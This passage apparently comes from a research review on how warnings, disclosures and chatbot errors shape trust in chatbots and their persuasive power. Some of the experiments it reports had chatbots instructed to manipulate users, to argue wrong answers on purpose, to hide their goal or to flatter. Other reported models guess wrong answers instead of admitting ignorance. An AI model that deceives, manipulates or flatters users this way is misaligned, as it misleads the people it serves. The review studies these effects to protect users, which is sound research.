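What participants hear in a debriefing also affects their trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison's closing correction would tend to restore it. In the conspiracy experiments, a second AI delivered most of the correction, which itself showed participants that chatbots can be useful. The DISARM participants learned that someone had instructed their chatbot to manipulate them, so they could blame the researchers rather than chatbots in general.

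Researchers could measure what a debriefing does to general trust by asking a random half of participants about their trust just before the debriefing and the other half just after. The difference between the two halves would be the effect of the debriefing. Most persuasion experiments already include a debriefing, so this would take little extra work. If researchers also gave some people an honest chatbot and others no chatbot, they could separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of learning that it was dishonest.

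### Seeing a chatbot make mistakes

Few users will ever learn that a chatbot had a secret plan for them, but most will catch one in a mistake. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that showed people real chatbot errors and then measured their general trust. (Medical or psychology journals may contain one.)

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, and it measured specific trust. In its first two experiments, 251 students discussed five reasoning questions with "an advisor", which was in fact GPT-4.5. On the first four questions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Afterwards, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

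| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Students learned the right answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Students who learned the right answers after each conversation trusted the always-wrong advisor much less. Among students who never learned them, the differences in trust were small enough to be due to chance. Errors evidently have little effect on trust if people don't notice them, and a chatbot that argues fluently for a wrong answer gives people little help in noticing. More surprisingly, even students who learned the answers rated an advisor that was wrong half the time almost as highly as one that was always right.

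The two columns come from separate experiments, so comparing them is less secure than comparing the rows. Jones and colleagues also did not tell students beforehand that the advisor was an AI, and they instructed it to argue for wrong answers, so its errors were deliberate. Students who had seen the always-wrong advisor's record rated accidental error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). They had reason to trust the advisor less but couldn't tell whether to doubt its ability or its purpose.

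Some evidence on general trust comes from people's own accounts. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, users described how chatbots' false statements had affected their trust in language models.

In that 2025 study, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. These answers depend on people remembering how much they used to trust chatbots, and the study had no comparison group. Some participants had not known that chatbots make things up, and probably lost trust when they saw the example in the survey. This was an accidental version of the missing experiment, and it suggests that the first error people recognise may affect their trust more than later ones.

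### From one chatbot to all of them

When people learn something bad about one AI system, they often apply it to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software for its job. People who read about the sabotage expected worse behaviour from that assistant and from others of the same kind. This spillover was about as strong for humans as for chatbots.

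In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. The spillover to AIs persisted, but the spillover to humans disappeared, perhaps because people already know so many other humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. If so, spillover may weaken as people get to know several chatbots and notice how they differ.

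These experiments measured moral judgements of imaginary assistants, not trust in real chatbots for information. But an AI's performance can also affect opinions of other AIs. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which an AI's wrong decision about welfare payments damaged opinions of other AIs more than a human official's wrong decision damaged opinions of other officials. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had used several algorithms became less willing to use unrelated ones after one performed badly.

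Spillover also depends on whom people blame. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* reports an experiment in which 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. They trusted the technician less when he made an error, but their trust in the AI did not detectably change. A sample of this size could have missed a small fall. Still, a user who can blame a person for a bad answer, such as whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions, may have less reason to distrust chatbots.

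The DISARM study gives a rough idea of how much distrust of one real chatbot spreads to others. Its disclosures concerned only the chatbot that participants had talked to. They lowered belief in that chatbot's good intentions by 1.51 points, and belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind by 0.37 points, about a quarter as much. The true proportion might be higher, because the control group learned of the manipulation after rating the chatbot but before rating AI assistants in general.

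## Whether lower trust changes beliefs, and whether it is an improvement

The DISARM disclosures lowered people's trust in a manipulative chatbot and made it far less able to change their beliefs. In other experiments, either trust or influence fell without a detectable fall in the other, so the loss of trust may not be why people resisted the chatbot.

### Trust and influence do not always fall together

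Influence here means how far a chatbot moves people towards the view it argues for.

| Treatment | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bias warning (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | General trust fell slightly | Fell by 28% |
| Persuasion warning (Orchinik and Rand) | No detectable change in general trust | Fell by 48% |
| Flattery labels (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Specific trust fell slightly | No detectable change |
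| Plain AI label (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No detectable change in specific trust | No detectable change |

The flattery labels may have slightly reduced the chatbot's influence. People who saw one rated themselves 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations less in the right about their conflict, depending on the label, than people who saw no label. That difference is almost as large as the 0.11 fall in performance trust, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to conclude that a label does not help only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's sense of being right, the intervals for the two flattery labels reach 0.19 and 0.20, so the study cannot conclude that either label does not help.

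If the labels did leave the chatbot's influence intact, this may be because flattery works by making people feel understood, and the labels did not detectably change that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters other users but assume it doesn't flatter them. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels offer "a false sense of protection", since a user who has become a little more sceptical may think she is safe.

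The evidence on plain AI labels is firmer. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before an EU rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI took effect. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one, and the data rule out an effect of the label on persuasion of more than 3.7 points either way. The researchers didn't ask about trust, but the label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

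A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. The largest change was in their awareness that someone had tried to persuade them, which was 0.49 standard deviations higher than with the label alone. They also reported more counterarguing. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, and people could recognise a tactic and resist it without lowering their opinion of chatbots. But the researchers asked about all this after measuring attitudes, so they can't establish that awareness came first and caused the resistance.

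### Whether trusting people are swayed more

Trust could affect persuasion as a moderator or as a mediator. It is a moderator if people's existing trust predicts how strongly a treatment will affect them, and a mediator if a warning lowers their trust and that loss then makes them harder to persuade.

*Just the Facts* has the best evidence on whether trust in AI affects how much a chatbot changes people's beliefs. It pooled three experiments with 2,594 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated. For each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, measured beforehand, the arguments reduced belief by a further 2.13 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.98). But they still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation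 below average.

The researchers randomized the conversations but not people's trust. People who trust AI may also be more curious or less attached to their theories, and either trait could make them easier to persuade. The 2.13 points are therefore a difference between people with different levels of trust, and lowering one person's trust by a point might change their response by more, by less or not at all.

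Even if the whole difference were causal, it would be too small to explain what the warnings did. Suppose trust had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as it seems to have had in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. The average reduction in belief was then about

10.7 + 1.6 × 2.13 ≈ 14.1 points.

The heavy bias warning lowered general trust by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.16 points on this scale. That would weaken the chatbot's effect by

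0.16 × 2.13 ≈ 0.34 points,

or about 2% of 14.1. The warning actually weakened persuasion by 28%. For the persuasion warning the mismatch is greater still. To halve the chatbot's effect through general trust alone, the warning would have had to lower trust by more than three points on the seven-point scale, and the estimated fall was about 0.05 points.

This comparison is rough because it applies a figure for conspiracy theories to economics and politics. A single trust question is also a noisy measure, which makes the link between trust and persuasion look weaker than it is. But correcting for a plausible amount of noise would raise the 2% only to about 4%, so these warnings are very unlikely to have worked mainly through general trust.

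Specific trust is a better candidate, but neither of these experiments measured it.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, a project in which 770 Italians had four weekly conversations with one of four chatbots about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. Afterwards they rated how much the conversation had changed their views. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of these ratings, ahead of personality, age and education. But people's conviction in their original position mostly stayed the same from week to week.

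The paper's title overstates this evidence. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and "changed my views" was the participants' own judgement. Trusting people also rated the chatbots as more human, so they may simply give chatbots higher ratings on most questions. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, and people who distrusted chatbots or found them tiresome may have been the first to drop out.

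### What happens when researchers vary the source

Researchers cannot randomly assign trust, but they can vary what people are told about who is talking. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports an experiment with 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. A chatbot, randomly labelled as an AI or a human, argued against the theory. Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by 12.9 with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). Belief hardly changed in the control group.

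The researchers then asked whether perceived neutrality could explain the gap. People rated the supposed human as 0.68 points more neutral, and each point of neutrality went with 5.65 points less belief at the end. Multiplying the two gives the part of the gap that could have run through neutrality:

0.68 × 5.65 ≈ 3.8 points.

That is nearly two-thirds of the gap. This is a standard mediation analysis with a common weakness: the experiment randomized the label but not how neutral each person found the source. Someone might rate the source as neutral because its arguments had convinced them.

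The label may not have been the only difference between the groups, either. The researchers had a model rewrite messages to sound human, with small grammatical errors and no compliments. If only the group with the human label got the rewritten messages, people may have been responding to the style. The result also conflicts with Tormala and his colleagues' belief that people see AI as the less biased source.

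Other experiments found that the label mattered less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that a chatbot's arguments worked even when people thought they came from a human. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that written messages moved 1,601 Americans' views on policy by 9.74 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between people told the author was an AI, people told it was a human expert and people told nothing.

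The chatbot's arguments mattered more. In another experiment in *Just the Facts*, the chatbot tried to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, though it still said that their theory was false. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 when the chatbot could use evidence. Trust still matters, because few participants could check the facts themselves, but most seem to have needed only enough trust to take the evidence seriously.

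### The argument for warnings

The usual case for warning people about chatbots can be set out in four steps:

1. Chatbots sometimes mislead people.
2. Warnings lower people's trust in chatbots.
3. People who trust chatbots less are misled less.
4. Therefore, warnings improve people's beliefs.

The first premise is true, but how often it holds depends heavily on the chatbot and on who wrote its instructions. The second is true of some warnings, though they usually lowered trust only slightly, and other warnings had no detectable effect on trust. A defender of warnings could drop the second premise, since the persuasion warning halved the chatbot's influence without clearly lowering trust.

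Some evidence supports the third premise, but most of it is correlational. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI less were harder to persuade, whether the argument was for a conspiracy theory or against one.

Distrust can also help people hold on to a false belief. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts of conspiracy believers arguing with a chatbot that tried to correct them. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." This person's low opinion of the chatbot's ability gave them a reason to ignore its evidence without examining it.

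So the conclusion follows from the three premises only if people also gain more by rejecting false claims than they lose by rejecting true ones.

### Discernment

Discernment means accepting accurate answers more readily than inaccurate ones. One simple measure is the percentage of right answers a person accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers she accepts. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and researchers test two different warnings. (The numbers are invented.)

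| | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 30 points |
| Blanket warning | 56 (70%) | 8 (40%) | 30 points |
| Selective warning | 68 (85%) | 6 (30%) | 55 points |

The blanket warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by 20 points each, so discernment stays the same. The user rejects four more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones. With the selective warning, she rejects six more wrong answers and only four more right ones. A survey might record lower trust in both cases.

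A blanket warning can still be worthwhile if mistakes are costly. If a share *e* of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and the warning lowers acceptance of all answers equally, it does more good than harm when

harm of accepting a wrong answer / loss from rejecting a right one > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

Here the right-hand side is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The harm from a wrong drug dose could easily be more than four times the loss from ignoring a correct one, particularly if the user who ignores it then asks a pharmacist. Believing the wrong release year for a film probably isn't more than four times as bad as ignoring the right one. If half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, the threshold would fall to 1.

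Orchinik and Rand make a similar distinction when they call for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. Their experiments can't show which effect their warning had, because the chatbot argued one side of political questions that usually have reasonable arguments on both. People who were less persuaded did not clearly become more or less accurate.

### When the chatbot was telling the truth

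In the experiment on bias warnings, researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view of most academic economists, so it mostly corrected people's beliefs. The heavy warning reduced its influence by 28%. If the economists are right, the warning left people with less accurate beliefs than they would have had without it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings worked whether or not the misconception matched the person's party. People apparently did not consider whether the supposed bias was relevant to the argument. A truthful source can still choose its facts selectively, so if ChatGPT leans left, a Republican has some reason to discount its arguments, but only when they favour the left. A Republican who supports rent control heard ChatGPT argue against it, which he should not expect from a chatbot with a progressive slant.

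The same warning could also protect people from a chatbot that misleads them. When Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories, people believed the theories more and trusted AI more afterwards. The DISARM disclosures prevented most of the harm from a manipulative chatbot and reduced people's undeserved trust in it.

Whether a warning does more good than harm therefore depends on which chatbots people use after reading it. Researchers could measure both effects by randomly giving people a truthful or a misleading chatbot and randomly showing half of each group the warning, but none of these experiments did so. If the warning reduced both chatbots' influence by the same percentage, it would have made people more sceptical without helping them tell the two apart.

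One comparison hints that a warning may reduce persuasion less when the evidence is good than when the arguments are weak. In *Just the Facts*, researchers told some conspiracy believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the notice. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the data make it unlikely that the notice halved the effect. Yet Orchinik and Rand's warning and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure of instructions each roughly halved persuasion on political questions. Perhaps facts about a conspiracy theory are harder to dismiss than a case for denser housing. But the notice in *Just the Facts* was also milder, since people were told only that the AI would try to persuade them.

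Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that showing people the instructions could hurt honest campaigns. People who saw them judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health department that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might get the same reaction.

### Too little reliance and too much

Rejecting correct answers is a common mistake. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined students' conversations with ChatGPT during a quiz. In 14.6% of attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong, while in about 4% they followed an incorrect one. These figures don't show that students were too suspicious overall, because if most of ChatGPT's suggestions were correct, students had many more chances to ignore a correct one than to follow an incorrect one.

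Some features of an answer seem to help people be more selective about what they trust. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources encouraged them to accept right ones and reject wrong ones. People were also less likely to follow a wrong answer if it contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although this depended on the wording.

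Talking to a reliable chatbot doesn't seem to be enough to teach people to spot misinformation. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged misinformation much more accurately while a chatbot was helping them, but their accuracy without its help got steadily worse over four weeks. The researchers suspect dependence on the chatbot or tiredness. If dependence is the cause, people could have a reason to rely less even on an accurate chatbot, because they may one day have to judge without it.

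### One level of trust for many chatbots

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know. In late 2026 this share was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's other figures imply a share of roughly two-thirds for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That model answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, out of the 32% it failed to answer correctly.

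These rates cover only the questions that each model didn't get right, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two chatbots each know the answers to 65 of 100 hard questions. On the other 35, one guesses wrongly 4% of the time and the other two-thirds of the time.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No full answer | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely guesses (4%) | 65 | About 1 | About 34 | 2% |
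| Often guesses (two-thirds) | 65 | About 23 | About 12 | 26% |

No single level of general trust suits both chatbots. A user who accepts every answer will do well with the first and badly with the second. A user suspicious enough to use the second well will waste time checking the first's answers or reject good ones.

Knowing which model gets the most questions right wouldn't solve her problem. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guess rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. When Claude Fable 5.1 gave an answer, it was about three times as likely to be wrong as one from Gemini 4 Carbon.

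Chatbots will usually make fewer mistakes than this in ordinary use, because everyday questions are easier than these and Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for the models. The difference between models still matters for anyone who asks about an obscure law or a rare disease. Reliability also changes with each new version, and a person's opinion of chatbots may be based on one they tried two years ago.

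People are unlikely to learn how much to trust each chatbot just by using it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering chatbot higher on both ability and morality. Test scores could help, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) questions what an everyday user would make of "85%" on a technical benchmark, and suggests simple summaries of a model's expected performance. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is equally true of both imaginary chatbots, so it would be more useful to tell users that one of them gets about a quarter of its answers to hard questions wrong.
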